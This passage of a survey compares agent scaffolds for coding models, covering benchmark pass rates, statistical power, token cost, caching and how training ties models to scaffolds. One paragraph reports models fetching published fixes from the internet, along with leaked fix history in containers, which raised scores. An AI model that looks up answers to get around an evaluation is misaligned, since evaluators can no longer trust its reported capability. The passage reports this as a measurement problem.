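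| Qwen3.6-35B | 66.6% | 69.7% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 78.2% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.7%, 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 95.1% | 93.1% |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This rules out an average difference of more than about 1 point in either direction, which a non-significant result alone would not do. The bounds are looser for single models. Eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds are within 5 points.

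DeepSeek's reruns show that a single run can mislead. In the first round, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.024). Over both rounds, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Similarly, HY4-Preview solved 26 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 21 in OpenCode in the first round, then 24 in every scaffold in the second.

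Results were similar on other kinds of work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran twice in each scaffold on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and the intervals ruled out differences between scaffolds of more than 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one round and last in the next.

### What a small test can detect

When two scaffolds attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails can show which is better. McNemar's exact test assumes that if the scaffolds are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that passed any such task.

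On 45 tasks, a disagreement rate of 13% means about six tasks. If all six favour the same scaffold, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. Any other split of six is far from significant:

| Passed only in A | Passed only in B | Gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 13.3 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1 | 8.9 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.69 |

With 45 tasks and one run each, no gap below 13.3 points, or six tasks, can reach the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If the scaffolds differ on only five tasks and the same one solves all five, p = 0.06. If they differ on more tasks, the same five-task gap has a higher p-value, such as 0.13 for a 6-to-1 split.

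According to Liu and Han, even a real difference of about 13 points would be significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks and the same disagreement rate, the two scaffolds would disagree on about 58 tasks. A split of 38 to 20, a gap of only 4 points, would then be significant. Liu and Han calculate that a set this large detects a true difference of about 5 points four times out of five. Running each task several times or averaging over several models can reveal smaller differences.

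### Exceptions in both directions

OpenCode had both the clearest loss and the largest gain in Liu and Han's study. It lost 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, probably in part because some answers were cut off.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent (90% interval 7 to 23). OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 tasks in each round, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 in one round and 20 in the other. The gap is less likely to be luck because it appeared in both rounds, but it is the largest of 21 differences on the hard set, and the largest of many estimates tends to be too high. On the larger set, the same two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

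Liu and Han also removed parts of Claude Code while running Claude Opus 5 on the hard tasks.

| Version of Claude Code | Tasks solved out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified, three runs | 36, 35, 35 |
| Without file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 |
| Without the command line | 34 |
| Release from a year earlier | 34 |

The version without a command line could still read and edit files, but it could not run the project's tests. Surprisingly, this had little effect on the score. One possible reason is that Opus 5 had seen some of these public fixes in training and needed less testing. The experiment also had only 45 tasks, too few to detect a moderate loss. Still, the result makes it unlikely that either set of tools is essential for this model on these tasks.

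### Why the comparisons disagree

The choice of scaffolds probably explains much of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as did Liu and Han, so a difference in model strength cannot explain the different results. Scores for seven general-purpose scaffolds spanned 10.2 points, but three widely used coding scaffolds scored within 2 points of each other on the larger set. The tasks also differ, since most of Claw-SWE-Bench is in languages other than Python.

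Weaker models sometimes have larger gaps. Qwen 3.6-flash had the lowest scores and by far the widest gap in Claw-SWE-Bench, as Inkling did in SWE-Bench Pro V2. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, this is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that solves 97% of the tasks in one scaffold can gain at most 3 points in another.

Running each scaffold only once also widens the gap between the best and worst scores when many scaffolds are compared, as it does on leaderboards. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of seven equally good scaffolds would differ by about 4 points on average. Chance could therefore explain most of a 5-point gap in Harness-Bench, but not most of the 39-point gap for Qwen3.8-27B.

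Looking up the published fix can give one scaffold an unfair lead, or hide real differences between scaffolds if they all allow it. Before Liu and Han blocked internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 runs (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

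Blocking the internet does not always keep agents from finding the fix. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their containers still held later versions of the code, including the fix. Deleting that history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw by 8.0 points. Their main comparison blocks the internet and removes the history, so leaked fixes cannot explain its large score gaps. Older leaderboard entries may not have had the same protections.

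## How much do scaffolds change cost?

Scaffolds with similar pass rates can differ several-fold in cost. Liu and Han compared Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. With some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another model it cost three to four times as much. Other studies report gaps of 40 times or more, but differences in how scaffolds count tokens may explain part of those gaps.

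### The range of measured costs

Liu and Han multiplied the tokens used in each run by the model vendor's list price. The table shows the average cost of one attempt at one task, in dollars for Claude Opus 5.5 and in Chinese yuan for the other models. Where there are two values, the second is from a rerun.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
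| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.97, 1.06 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, 45 hard tasks | 2.86, 2.42 | 2.41, 1.63 | 4.13, 3.20 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0.148 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hard tasks | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

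No scaffold is always the cheapest. OpenCode cost least with GLM-5.3-Flash and most with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the same 45 tasks.

Costs also vary between reruns. HY4-Preview's average cost in OpenCode fell by a third on a rerun, so a gap of a few percent means little. The cost of a single task varies even more. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in OpenHands four times on each SWE-bench Verified task. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

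On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with pass rates less than 2 points apart. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds they tested.

A higher cost can also come with a lower score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek's own scaffold, where it scored 8 points lower. Most of the extra cost came from longer runs, which averaged 189 model calls per task, compared with 41 in PI. Claude Opus 5, however, cost more in PI than in any of the other four scaffolds tested with it, at $20.28 per task.

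### Three sources of input tokens

Liu and Han trace the cost differences to the fixed text that a scaffold sends at every step (the system prompt and tool definitions), the history it keeps, and the number of steps.

Suppose the fixed text has F tokens, each step adds g tokens to the history, and the scaffold never shortens it. Over T steps, the model receives a total of about

F·T + g·T(T − 1)/2

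input tokens. The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with its square. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses a similar sum to estimate the token use of its own agents. Going from 50 steps to 100 doubles the fixed text and roughly quadruples the resent history.

The next table applies the formula to a 100-step run, using the fixed text and the growth per step that Liu and Han measured with GLM-5.3-Flash.

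| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text per step | 16,600 | 7,000 | 800 |
| Growth of history per step | 937 | 681 | 648 |
| Fixed text over 100 steps | 1.66 million | 0.70 million | 0.08 million |
| History over 100 steps | 4.64 million | 3.37 million | 3.21 million |
| Total input | 6.30 million | 4.07 million | 3.29 million |

Claude Code's fixed text is about 20 times as long as mini-SWE-agent's, but its total input is only 1.9 times as large, because most of the input is history. Its history also grows faster, although individual tool results are about the same size in all three scaffolds. Liu and Han infer from the token counts that Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history.

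In the real runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code averaged 88 steps, mini-SWE-agent 80 and OpenCode 55. OpenCode's shorter runs help explain why it was cheapest even though it has more fixed text than mini-SWE-agent.

Fixed text matters most in short runs. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) attributes 75% of the cost of its Claude Code runs to fixed text. Those runs averaged about ten model calls, and the formula gives a similar share, 80% of the input, for ten steps. At the growth rate in the table, Claude Code's history overtakes its fixed text after about 36 steps. SyFI TraceLab reports that in real coding sessions with Claude, tool steps that lengthen the context add 1,929 tokens on average. At that rate, history would overtake fixed text after only about 18 steps.

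### Why the lightest scaffold used the most tokens

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used more tokens than the other two scaffolds because its runs were longer. It averaged 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code and 88 in OpenCode. Its history grew more slowly than Claude Code's, by 1,037 tokens per step compared with 1,308. With these averages, the formula gives about 10.4 million input tokens for mini-SWE-agent, 8.7 million for Claude Code and 4.9 million for OpenCode.

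If mini-SWE-agent had also taken 104 steps, it would have used about 5.6 million input tokens, so taking 36% more steps raised its input by over 80%. But a bash-only scaffold does not always need more steps. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, Nemotron-3 550B made fewer tool calls with bash alone.

Despite the difference in tokens, mini-SWE-agent cost only 4% more than Claude Code with this model (1.02 yuan per task versus 0.98), mainly because DeepSeek charges very little for text it has recently processed.

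### What cached input costs

Prompt caching lets model providers store the work of processing a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with the same text. It suits agents because each step resends nearly everything from the step before. In a test with four models, *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that it cut the cost of long agent sessions by 41% to 80%.

The discount varies by provider. Cached input costs 28.7% of the normal price with GLM-5.3-Flash, about 10% with Anthropic's models and 3.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the 100-step example, Claude Code sends 1.58 million more tokens of fixed text than mini-SWE-agent. If the first step is at full price and the other 99 use the cache, the extra text costs as much as:

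- 465,000 full-price tokens at GLM's rate
- 172,000 at Anthropic's rate, ignoring its small surcharge for storing new text
- 67,000 at DeepSeek's rate

Cheaper caching does not always narrow the gap in total cost between two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code cost 5% less than mini-SWE-agent, and would have cost 21% less at GLM's prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost 1.86 times as much as mini-SWE-agent, but would have cost 2.09 times as much at DeepSeek's prices. One likely reason is that Claude Code's runs with GLM also contained more new text and output, which caching does not discount.

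Cached input can be the largest cost even though it is discounted. Bai and colleagues found this in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, from setup to the final checks.

A scaffold that takes more of its input from the cache can still cost more to run. In Li and colleagues' study, openJiuwen took 94% to 99% of its input from the cache, compared with 49% to 77% for the other scaffolds, but it cost more than PI in 13 of 15 comparisons with the same model and benchmark.

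*Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that shortening the history can interfere with caching, because the start of the new prompt has to match the old one exactly. If a scaffold removes an old tool output, the provider has to process everything after it again. In the earlier elision example, the scaffold cut an 80,000-token history to 48,000, of which only the first 4,000 tokens stayed the same. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the next step costs the same as 44,400 full-price tokens instead of 8,000. Each later step saves the equivalent of 3,200 full-price tokens, so the agent needs about 12 more steps to recover the extra cost.

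Shorter tool output can also make the agent do more work. Weinberger and Hozez tested a program that compresses tool output before the model receives it. The most aggressive version removed 38.4% of the tool-output tokens but raised the bill by 6.8%. Tool output had accounted for only about 3% of the cost, and compression sometimes led the agent to search again or run extra tests.

### The largest reported gaps

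*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that, with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million versus about 28,000). The gap was similar with MiniMax M2.5, and pass rates differed by at most 8 points.

Part of this gap may be an accounting error. Goose reports a single total, which works out to only about 750 tokens per step. That is probably less than its system prompt and tool definitions alone, so the total may omit much of the re-sent input. OpenHands and OpenCode report tokens the same way, so the comparison between them is more reliable. With Qwen, OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands, and with MiniMax it used 1.8 times as many.

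*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports an even larger gap. On one software task, the same 27-billion-parameter model used 17,416 tokens in a scaffold called Tau and 2.4 million in Codex, 139 times as many. These figures come from one run with each scaffold, and the Codex run also had an extra tool server attached.

### Cost per solved task

With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, including the cost of failed attempts. Over two runs, 41 of 90 attempts succeeded in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, Claude Code's five additional solutions cost about 25 yuan each.

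Failed runs can be expensive because agents often keep working on tasks they cannot solve. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold.

But a scaffold can also have a low cost per solved task because its runs end early. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, Nemotron-3 30B cost about $0.59 per solved Terminal-Bench task with bash alone and $1.04 with typed tools. It solved only 3.4% of the tasks with bash alone, compared with 13.5% with typed tools.

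### Comparing scaffolds with an equal budget

A scaffold can score higher because it lets the model do more work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several versions of a Codex-based scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and the versions with higher scores also cost more. The extra work may have raised the scores, but higher scores may also have raised the cost, because an agent that reaches a new level has more left to do.

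Extra spending does not always improve accuracy. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files more often.

A fair comparison therefore needs a common limit, and each possible limit favours different scaffolds:

- Steps are easy to count but unequal in size. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the average step sent 75,000 input tokens in Claude Code and 35,000 in OpenCode. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) gave a plain web agent more steps to offset the tokens that other agents spent on memory, but could match the budgets only roughly.
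- Tokens measure the amount of text more directly, but cached input, new input and output have very different prices.
- Time matters to someone waiting for a result, but it also depends on the provider's speed and the tests. In Dan and colleagues' runs, testing, building and checking code took 30% to 58% of GLM-5.3's time.
- Money is closest to what a user cares about, but the result can change with the price list.

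Giving every scaffold the same compaction threshold does not equalise any of these. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out that such a threshold limits the size of a single prompt, not the total over a run.

Liu and Han show how much the choice can matter. Their three scaffolds scored almost the same on the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han then rescored the same runs, counting any run that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure.

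| Scaffold | No limit | Output limit | Median output per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 82.7% | 53.5% | 6,400 tokens |
| OpenCode | 82.9% | 49.2% | 7,300 tokens |
| mini-SWE-agent | 82.7% | 33.7% | 9,900 tokens |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied without the limit, but Claude Code led by 20 points with it. The three scaffolds' average costs were within about 3% of each other, so a spending limit would probably have separated their scores much less.

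This rescoring is also harsher than a real limit, because a run might already have had a working patch when it passed 7,900 tokens. An agent that knew about the limit might also have used fewer tokens, but an experiment in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives little support for that. In the experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model tried to repair short Python programs, and the main limit allowed about two attempts.

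The model solved 57.9% of the tasks when the prompt stated the limit, and 60.7% when the prompt instead contained an unrelated sentence of similar length. With neither sentence, it solved 53.5% under the limit and 73.5% without it. The limit also cut token use per solved task by a factor of almost 12, from 13,720 to 1,179, mostly by stopping runs that would have continued to a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

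## Why does the best scaffold depend on the model?

Models learn particular tools and formats during training, so a scaffold that suits one model can be a poor fit for another. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 scored 27 points higher in OpenHands than in PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored 11 points lower in OpenHands. Experiments with small open-weight models show that training can produce differences this large. The developers of Claude and GPT do not publish how they train their models, so it is unknown whether training caused the differences on Terminal-Bench.

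### What interaction means

Model–scaffold interaction is the part of a score that comes from how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold, beyond the average quality of each. Scores from Li and colleagues illustrate the calculation.

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 54.8% |
| Average | 53.2% | 45.2% | 49.2% |

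Without interaction, each score would equal the model's average plus the scaffold's average, minus the overall average. For Claude in OpenHands, that gives 47.6%. The real score is 9.5 points higher, and this difference is the interaction:

interaction(m, h) = s(m, h) − s(m, ·) − s(·, h) + s(·, ·)

Here s(m, h) is the score of model m in scaffold h, and a dot in place of m or h means an average over all models or all scaffolds. In a table of two models and two scaffolds, the interaction has the same size in every cell, positive on one diagonal and negative on the other.

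In this example, the interaction is large enough to reverse the models' ranking. Claude leads by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trails by 30.2 in PI. OpenHands is the better scaffold on average but the worse one for GPT-6 Astra.

### The full score matrix

Li and colleagues tested five models in each of four scaffolds, and also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. They ran each of these 22 pairings on 120 tasks from TUA-Bench, 99 professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam and 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, for 66 configurations in all. The first two benchmarks give partial credit. The last column of the table shows the results for Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex.

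| Benchmark | Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 61.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 56.2 | 53.6 | 63.0 | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 64.4 | – |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.5 | 51.9 | 57.6 | 62.6 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 53.1 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
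| | GPT-6 Astra | 53.9 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 56.3 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 48.3 | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 39.2 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 54.9 | – |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.2 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 50.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |
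| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

The study has no reruns to show how much its scores vary by chance. In Liu and Han's work, results differed between reruns on about 13% of hard tasks. At that rate, the gap between two scores on 63 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the difference between two such gaps would have one of about 6.4 points. Claude's lead over GPT changes by 38 points between OpenHands and PI. Chance is very unlikely to explain a change that large, even though it is the largest contrast in the study.

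Many smaller differences could be due to chance. The best scaffold varies by benchmark for four of the five models, but on Terminal-Bench, the best scaffolds for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lead by a single task.

Kimi K3 is the exception, because openJiuwen is its best scaffold on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. On Terminal-Bench, openJiuwen did better than the next-best scaffold on eight tasks and worse on one, so the lead does not come from a few unusual tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, it beat PI by 24.8 points on life-science tasks but trailed by 2.3 on computing and mathematics. openJiuwen leads partly because it avoids the malformed edit calls that ended many of Kimi's runs in OpenHands.

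However, Li and colleagues assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves, because the framework has no ready-made one for these benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks, they also made it report the remaining time before each model call, which may have helped.

### A similar result with repeated runs

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran every task four times. The table shows average scores on 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long planning tasks.

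| Benchmark | Model | OpenCode | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 45 tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.2% | 36.1% |
| | MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 30.6% |
| | Kimi K2.7 | 48.9% | 10.6% |
| LOCA-Bench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.0% | 50.7% |
| | MiniMax M3 | 21.0% | 87.0% |
| | Kimi K2.7 | 27.7% | 54.0% |

On the SWE-bench tasks, MiniMax leads DeepSeek by 30.6 points in OpenCode and trails by 5.6 in Codex CLI. With only 45 tasks, the 5.6-point gap could be chance, but the change between scaffolds is too large to be. On LOCA-Bench, all three models do much better in Codex CLI, so the type of task matters as well as the model.

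One scaffold can still work well with several models. Across six benchmarks, OpenCode was the best overall for MiniMax and Kimi and close to the best for a Qwen model.

### Is the vendor's own scaffold the best?

A company can train its model in its own scaffold and design the scaffold around the model's tendencies, but the evidence is mixed on whether the two work best together.

In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on TUA-Bench and Agents' Last Exam, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but it trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench. GPT scored 2.2 to 4.8 points lower in Codex than in its best scaffold on all three benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest in DeepSeek Harness on two of the three. Most of these gaps are small for results from single runs, and Arjmandi also found no clear advantage for vendors' scaffolds.

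Smaller models may depend more on their vendor's scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and in Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
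| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The smallest model gained the most. This could mean that OpenAI trained these models on Codex's tools, or that small models need more help from any scaffold. Running them in another company's full scaffold would help separate these explanations, but CAIS did not do that.

Claude models seemed to lose little from using the plain command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported, and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with a reported 51.6%. These comparisons are rougher because CAIS and Anthropic ran the tests separately.

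Equal budgets may also put a vendor's scaffold at a disadvantage. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) raises the possibility that these scaffolds need more tokens than simpler ones.

Vendors' scaffolds also work much better with some outside models than with others. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from other companies on 98 scientific tasks.

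| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

GLM-5.3-Flash beats Gemini by 25 points in Claude Code and loses to it by 5 in Codex. Each model's better scaffold was the same in biology, in physics, and in chemistry and materials science, so a few odd tasks probably do not explain the reversal.

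### How training ties a model to a scaffold

After learning from large amounts of text, a model is usually trained further as an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate recorded runs. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Both methods use a scaffold, so the model learns that scaffold's tool names, edit formats and error messages along with the task.

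For example, a model might learn to fix the Django bug by calling a tool named `edit_file` with the old and new text. In a scaffold whose edit tool has another name or takes a patch, the model may produce the right fix but put it in a call that the scaffold cannot execute.

Even a trivial change to the scaffold can matter. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on simple web tasks. At each step, the model received a list of fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. Reversing the order of the fields cut its success rate from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the contents of the fields and the correct actions stayed the same. Turning the menu of actions into a list had almost no effect.

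Mu and colleagues separate what a scaffold makes possible from how well a given model uses it:

J = C − M

J is the model's result in the scaffold, C is the best result any model could achieve there (the ceiling), and M is what this model loses by choosing worse actions (the mismatch). J includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, so it can be negative. With the fields in their usual order, C was 0.438 and M was 0.015, so J was 0.423. Reversing the order left C unchanged and raised M to 0.484, so J fell to −0.046.

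Further training can change which of two scaffolds works better. Mu and colleagues added an action that performs two clicks at once. This raised the performance ceiling slightly, but it raised the trained model's mismatch with the scaffold about ten times as much, so the model did worse. After more training in the new scaffold, the model did better than a copy given the same amount of extra training in the old one. Comparing scaffolds with a fixed model can therefore favour the one the model was trained in.

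This was a very small model that chose from a menu of actions. Larger models with more varied training may be less fragile.

### Moving a trained model to another scaffold

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) looked for the same problem in coding agents by comparing four fine-tuned models with their base models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
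|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model was trained only on OpenHands runs, and it scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action.

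Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the divergence, because the base models vary less. Their results support this only in part. The Nebius model's base also did badly in mini-SWE-agent, so some of the 29 points reflect a scaffold that is hard for models of this size. Fine-tuning on OpenHands runs raised the Nebius model's score by 24.5 points in OpenHands and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. But SWE-Lego, which was also trained on OpenHands runs, gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). Most of the OpenHands scores come from other reports, whose settings may differ.

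They suggest that models mainly learn a scaffold's way of planning. But asking two of the fine-tuned models to start by writing a plan raised their scores by only about 2 points, far less than most of the losses.

Part of what a model learns in one scaffold carries over to another. In *SKT* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model learned to use written skills in either OpenCode or deepagents. When tested in the other scaffold, it still scored 4.4 to 9.9 points higher than the untrained model.

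A scaffold can also adapt to the model. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite's 300 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% in a scaffold developed alongside it. The number of runs that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64, which probably explains much of the gap.

### Knowing the task and knowing the interface

*Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task competence (the knowledge needed to solve a problem) from interface competence (the ability to act on that knowledge through a particular scaffold). It tests whether a model can learn the two separately.

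Lee and colleagues used "rehearsal" to teach the model only the interface. The instructions list the exact operations, and the model only has to carry them out in the target scaffold. For the Django bug, the instructions would specify the file, the two lines and the replacement text. They trained the model on successful runs from other scaffolds to teach it the task.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B. BFCL tests function calls over several turns, MedAgentBench uses simulated patient records, and Reasoning Gym consists of generated puzzles.

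| Benchmark and target interface | Base model | Task training elsewhere | Rehearsal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, built-in function calls | 44.6% | 8.5% | 32.5% | 58.8% |
| MedAgentBench, Terminus-2 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 34.4% |
| Reasoning Gym, Terminus-2 | 18.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 37.0% |

On BFCL, each kind of training alone lowered the score, but combining them raised it by 14 points. The model had apparently learned useful things from the other scaffolds but could apply them only after practising the target interface. The combination did about as well as training directly on BFCL tasks in the target interface (55.2%). On Reasoning Gym, direct training was much better, at 54.7%.

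Training in one scaffold could also make the model fail in another. After fine-tuning on BFCL runs with built-in function calls, the model's score with actions written in JSON fell from 33.5% to 0.1%. Training on three interfaces together prevented such collapses.

Reinforcement learning in a single scaffold caused no comparable losses. This may be because it builds on the model's own attempts, or because it updated the model only on text the model had written, whereas the fine-tuning also trained the model to predict the scaffold's messages. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

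### Training in the scaffold itself

Training can teach a model to use a scaffold it initially handles badly. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B in each of four scaffolds, then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the same scaffold.

| Scaffold | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
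| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| PI | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Training helped most in Codex, whose tools were probably unfamiliar to the model, and least in Qwen Code, which comes from the model's own vendor. Training used only 293 tasks, and the model could already solve a third of the benchmark in other scaffolds, so most of the gain in Codex probably came from learning to use Codex.

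Training in several scaffolds at once does not reliably produce a model that works equally well in every scaffold. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on runs from four scaffolds. Its average score in those scaffolds rose by less than 1 point, while its scores in the best and worst of them were 7.1 points apart. It showed no significant gain in a fifth, unfamiliar scaffold. The model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks even in its best scaffold, so a stronger model might learn more from the same method.

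Kimi K3 is a stronger example. Le and colleagues note that its developer varied the scaffold's configuration during training, but the model's scores still differed by 14 to 18 points between scaffolds in Li and colleagues' study.

Some scaffold improvements help more than one model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to improve a bash-only scaffold automatically. The improved scaffold also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%, without further changes for Claude.

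### What remains unexplained

None of this explains why Claude Opus 5 does so badly in PI on Terminal-Bench. Like Claude Code, PI has tools for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands, so missing tools are an unlikely cause. The exact format of the tools, PI's lack of a default timeout and its handling of cut-off replies could each matter. Li and colleagues compared whole scaffolds, so they could not measure the effect of each difference separately.

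Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish which scaffolds, tool formats or recorded runs they use in training. The training experiments above used open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far their results apply to much larger models. Outside researchers could still test part of the explanation by giving a closed model the same tools under different names and formats. A large change in its score would show that the model depends on a familiar interface, but not where the model learned that interface.

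## Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

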